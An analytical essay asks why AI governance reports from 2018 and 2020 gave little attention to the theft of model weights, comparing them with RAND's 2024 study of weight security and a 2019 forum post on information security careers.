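In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which describes 38 ways thieves might get the weights of the most advanced models, sorted into nine groups. The earlier documents mention most of these groups, but usually in connection with something other than a model.

| Group of attacks in the RAND study | Nearest passage in 2018 or 2020 | Does the passage concern copying a model? |
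|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the developer's machines | Automated hacking (2018) | No |
| Stealing passwords and keys | A robot operator's stolen password (2018) | No |
| Defeating the system that controls access | Access restrictions built into hardware (2018) | Only by implication |
| Getting round the main security system altogether | None | No |
| Attacks specific to AI, such as extraction | The extraction scenario (2018) | Yes |
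| Unusual routes to data, such as signals that hardware gives off | Chips that give nothing away to outsiders (2018) | Partly, since the signals could reveal how a system works |
| Physical access to machines | Stolen hardware that can't duplicate an AI (2018) | Yes |
| Tampering by suppliers | Weakened chips (2018) | No, the worry is spying and sabotage |
| Recruiting, bribing or threatening staff | Insiders who misuse a system (2018), an untrusted employee (2020) | No, the 2020 employee gets at raw training data |

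Brundage and colleagues therefore knew how attackers work, but they didn't view the weights as a single target that an attacker could reach in all these ways.

The RAND study also divides attackers into five classes and defines a security level for each. A developer at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class and below.

| Level | Attackers | Rough limit on one operation |
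|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

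In 2018 Brundage and colleagues distinguished only between well-resourced attackers and less capable ones. This distinction showed that some thieves are harder to stop than others, but a developer couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on security.

Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and let fewer people access them. They also recommended stronger protection for model interfaces, an insider-threat programme, several layers of defence, realistic outside red teams, and confidential computing. The 2018 and 2020 reports both recommend red teams, and the 2020 report adds secure enclaves. Neither recommends keeping the weights on a few monitored systems or restricting access to them, though a small laboratory could have done both in 2018 without buying special equipment.

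Developers now make public commitments about protecting their models from theft, which they did not do in 2018. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its weights required approval from two people and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them, mainly to stop attackers other than states. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to recommend how much security models with particular dangerous abilities should have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has signatories specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. In 2026 large developers in California also have to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Outsiders still have little evidence of how well any of these measures work.

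### A warning from June 2019

People close to the authors had noticed the problem by June 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser posted *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.) Both worked on such risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded research on them, but they weren't writing on its behalf.

They expected states and other attackers, with growing skill and resources, to try to steal intellectual property from leading AI projects. Unless highly skilled security teams stopped them, a malicious or careless group might steal transformative AI and be the first to deploy it. Theft could also make races more dangerous, as developers rushed and left too little time for safety research and testing. Dafoe had made most of this second argument ten months earlier, without mentioning theft.

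Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that, as far as they knew, this was "a common view" among people who had studied AI alignment and strategy for several years, although those people disagreed about the details and about which risks were largest.

Open Philanthropy had already tried to address this by looking for a full-time security expert. It began the search in February 2018, the month the Malicious Use report came out, and still hadn't found anyone sixteen months later. The expert was to assess which protective measures were feasible, help the organisations Open Philanthropy funded to adopt them, and attract others to the field.

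Zabel and Muehlhauser described several obstacles to Open Philanthropy hiring a security expert to work with its grantees. Good security experts could choose among large, prestigious projects and often earned six or seven figures a year. The job was unusual and might not help the expert's later career. Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge candidates easily, and was wary of telling a new employee about its grantees' weaknesses. Grantees might also feel that they couldn't turn away an expert sent by their funder.

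They estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks could then use three to 15 security experts, mostly for AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and could plausibly exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified. They suggested training at a company such as Google or an intelligence agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. One reader commented that the post had prompted him to apply for six months of security work at Google, which he was about to start.

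The idea spread slowly. 80,000 Hours, which advises many people in the movement on careers, was considering research into the subject in 2019. Almost four years later, it made information security one of its priorities in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

The post matters here because Zabel and Muehlhauser, who wrote it, knew many of the same people as those who wrote the three documents. The Malicious Use report lists Helen Toner's affiliation as Open Philanthropy. Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser in August 2018. Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked staff at OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology for feedback. Brundage, Dafoe and Toner worked at those three places when the verifiable-claims report came out ten months after the post.

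Someone in this circle had therefore very likely thought of theft by April 2020. The evidence for early 2018 is weaker. The "common view" was the impression of two people in 2019, and Open Philanthropy also wanted its expert to help with biosecurity, where notes on how to prevent an attack could help someone carry one out. Toner may not have known about the search.

The post also suggests that people handled the problem by hiring and giving private advice. An author who knew that a funder was looking for a security expert may have seen less need to write about theft. Some may have been discreet because a public account of how badly laboratories guard their models could help thieves. But discretion can explain only the lack of detail, since general advice, such as letting fewer people access the weights, doesn't help a thief.

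### Was it too early?

None of the three documents explains why it does not discuss theft. They do state their scope, their view of the field and some of their concerns, from which a reader can infer possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that theft lay outside the reports' scope, but the Malicious Use report is evidence against this. Although it covered only the next five years, and Brundage and colleagues may have expected theft to become serious later, they included extraction in their list of near-term scenarios, so they counted the loss of a model as a near-term threat. The five-year period also ran until February 2023, well after OpenAI began withholding the weights of GPT-3.

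Dafoe wanted to study extreme risks from advanced systems, so scope doesn't explain his silence on model theft. In his introduction, he imagines a laboratory that, with a big push, could develop superhuman abilities within six to 24 months, perhaps in areas such as cyber-operations, engineering or AI research. He asks which abilities would come first, how to build the system safely and which deployment plans would work best. Every major government would want such a system, but Dafoe doesn't ask whether the laboratory could prevent its theft.

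One possible reason is that researchers published so much that there was little to steal. Brundage and colleagues described this openness but did not offer it as a reason to ignore theft, and it is a weak reason in the case of trained models. Their description of what researchers usually shared ranges from rough outlines to source code and does not include trained models. They also asked developers to consider publishing less, which would leave more to steal. By April 2020, OpenAI had already spent nine months withholding the largest version of GPT-2.

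A better explanation is that models were still too limited or too cheap to be worth stealing. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues observed that AI systems did well on only a small share of the tasks people can do. A stolen image classifier, for example, could only classify images. In 2019 two students rebuilt even GPT-2 for only about $50,000 in computing.

Narrow models could still be valuable to people who wanted to evade them. Malware detectors often use machine learning, and a criminal with a private copy of one could keep altering a virus until the copy no longer detected it. But Brundage and colleagues pointed out that attackers could already buy antivirus software and compare its updates, or test a file against more than 60 security tools on a public website. These methods were so similar to having a stolen copy that attackers had little reason to break into a security company.

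I find this explanation fairly convincing for February 2018, but less so over the next two years, as models grew. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues noted that some systems already needed several machines just to run. The explanation also fits Dafoe poorly, because he was writing about systems that would be neither narrow nor cheap.

### Were thieves unstoppable, or was secrecy suspect?

The Malicious Use report's sentence about espionage comes closest to a stated reason. Security advice may seem pointless if a determined state will get what it wants anyway. Brundage and colleagues didn't go that far, and they wrote only about code. Zabel and Muehlhauser also expected attacks by states, but concluded that AI projects would need excellent security teams. They argued for recruiting people who cared about catastrophic risk, partly because such people might focus more than other experts on resisting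 states.

RAND's classes of attacker show why "states" is too broad a category. An agency with $2 billion could pay for 200 operations at the upper limit of the fourth class, but only two at the limit of the fifth. A developer that reaches level 4 can still lose its weights, but only if a government ranks the theft among its top priorities. Nevo and colleagues did not think developers could yet reach level 5, so the remark about espionage was right about the most determined attackers, but it has little bearing on the much larger number of operations that good security could stop.

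Another possible reason is distrust of corporate secrecy. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues warned companies not to use the risk of misuse as a pretext for protecting their competitive position. Perhaps they didn't want to give companies another argument for secrecy, but this is a guess, and much of their other advice counts against it. They suggested that companies could offer models only through central access, and that groups sharing risky results could require good information security from their members. Protecting the files of a model that a company has already decided to withhold also doesn't reduce public access any further.

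### What the 2020 authors chose to cover

Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to support their claims, including those about security, so they had reason to ask how a company could prove that it guarded its weights. But advice on protecting models from theft may have seemed out of place in a report meant to help outsiders check what developers say.

The report's purpose helps explain how it discusses theft where it mentions it. The chapter on privacy techniques lists unacceptable access to a model as a risk and gives two examples: the model might represent one person's preferences, or intellectual property law might protect it. The harm in these cases falls on the person described or the owner. Neither example involves a thief who uses a dangerous model against other people, although the report shares several authors with a long report on malicious use from two years earlier.

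They also said that they paid particular attention to mechanisms "that the authors have expertise in" and for which the April 2019 workshop had identified useful next steps. Footnotes give similar reasons for limiting the discussion of red teaming to safety and security, and for recommending standard tools in privacy research but not in other areas. These statements are the closest thing in the three documents to an admission that the contents depended on who took part.

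### Who was in the room

Security experts contributed to this work alongside philosophers and AI researchers. The Oxford workshop included Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who wrote a standard textbook on security engineering, and Ben Laurie, a well-known security engineer then at DeepMind. The Malicious Use report lists as authors Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that promotes encryption. It also thanks several other security researchers for comments.

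Laurie, by then at Google, co-wrote the verifiable-claims report. His co-authors included Rosario Cammarota of Intel; Heidy Khlaaf of Adelard, which assesses safety-critical systems; and Andrew Lohn of RAND, which published the study of model weights four years later.

Still, security is a large field, and people tend to write about the part they know. Filar and Hyrum Anderson had worked on programs that learn to evade malware detectors, a subject the Malicious Use report discusses in detail. They are not on the list of workshop participants, so they probably had no part in the vote on which countermeasures to pursue. Judging by affiliations alone, few if any of the contributors protected an AI laboratory's own network, though Laurie may have been an exception. But affiliations are a poor guide to what people know, and Ross Anderson would have known that thieves copy valuable files.

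There was also a general shortage of security staff. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 82 per cent of decision-makers in eight countries reported that their organisations lacked cybersecurity skills, which fits Open Philanthropy's experience. The shortage probably made laboratories slower to protect their models. It is a weak explanation for why the reports gave theft so little attention, because recommending that developers protect their weights takes much less expertise than protecting them.

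### Leaving it to the companies

Governance researchers may have expected developers to protect their models without being told to, since a company that spends a lot on a model has an obvious reason to guard it. Dafoe wrote in his preface that he covered risks more than opportunities partly because the market was often less likely to deal with risks. By the same logic, he could leave out a risk that the market would deal with.

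The Malicious Use report states this reasoning more directly. Brundage and colleagues thought that a single organisation, such as a research laboratory or start-up, would probably take some defensive measures once they were feasible and worth the cost. They worried more about potential victims who couldn't easily protect themselves, including individuals, small businesses, poorly funded states and companies slow to adopt new technology. A laboratory can secure its model weights on its own, so the same reasoning would make theft a lesser concern. The report never applies the argument to theft, so this explanation is also an inference, but it fits both of the 2018 documents despite their different scopes.

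This reason for saying nothing is seriously flawed, because the developer pays for only part of the damage. Suppose a company faces a 10 per cent chance each year that someone will steal its model. The theft would cost the company $5 million and do $200 million of damage to people the thief then defrauds or attacks. Security that removes the risk costs $2 million a year. The company's own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the protection. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $20.5 million a year, more than ten times the price of the security.

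Brundage and colleagues noted that people whose personal data leaks from a company usually can't improve that company's defences, and that regulation might be needed to correct the incentives. People whom a stolen model could harm are in the same position. Zabel and Muehlhauser applied the point to AI and biosecurity, predicting that several security concerns related to catastrophic risk would be "under-addressed by default".

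### What the authors did later

None of the best-known authors, including Brundage, Avin, Clark, Toner and Dafoe, seems to have explained publicly why the early documents said so little about theft. Later work by some of them shows that their priorities changed, or at least became more visible.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Malicious Use report while at OpenAI, later helped found Anthropic, which has designed systems to keep its weights encrypted and asked chip makers for better hardware protection. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. In May 2024, he and two others introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. One of the framework's two main kinds of safeguard aims to prevent the exfiltration of model weights.

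By then these authors worked for companies with expensive models to lose, and the models were far more capable. Theft may not have seemed urgent in 2018, or they may have always worried about it but left it to others. Their later work is equally consistent with both explanations.

### The risk of hindsight

Brundage and colleagues arguably had their priorities right for the time. By February 2018, researchers had already shown that AI could write convincing phishing messages and that small changes to an image could fool a classifier. These attacks could affect anyone, while very few people owned a model worth stealing. Extraction was one of 19 kinds of attack they listed, which ranged from personalised propaganda to swarms of drones, and readers in 2018 could not be sure which would matter most eight years later.

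Comparison with the RAND study is especially unfair. Nevo and colleagues wrote a whole report on this one subject, after models like GPT-4 had made its importance obvious. Almost any general report from 2018 would cover few of the 38 attacks they list.

The main public dispute over stolen models in 2025 and 2026 concerns companies that imitate a rival's model from its answers. The Malicious Use report covered this method, known as extraction, better than it covered the copying of files, so its emphasis also looks more reasonable than the comparison suggests. But the public record is skewed towards thefts that somebody notices. A provider can look for extraction by counting suspicious accounts, whereas a company whose weights have been copied may never find out, and may say nothing if it does.

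The strongest argument that 2018 was not too early is that security takes a long time to build. Open Philanthropy looked for one expert for 16 months without finding one. Laboratories had to hire staff, change how their researchers worked and wait for chip makers to add protection to new designs. Only 28 months passed between the Malicious Use report and the release of GPT-3. Developers who waited until their models were clearly worth stealing would have started protecting them too late.

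Including a warning would also have taken little effort. The post by Zabel and Muehlhauser is a fairer standard than the RAND study because it shows what people in the same circle could write at the time. The post still has obvious gaps. It mentions stolen technology and intellectual property but not weights, does not discuss extraction, and lists a security team's tasks without recommending specific protections for a model. It is also easier to admire the post now because developers share its concern.

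The post makes its case about AI theft in two short paragraphs. The verifiable-claims report, published ten months later, runs to dozens of pages but doesn't make that case. The two documents from 2018 came before the post, so their authors could not have read it, but they could have made the same argument because it doesn't depend on anything that happened after February 2018.
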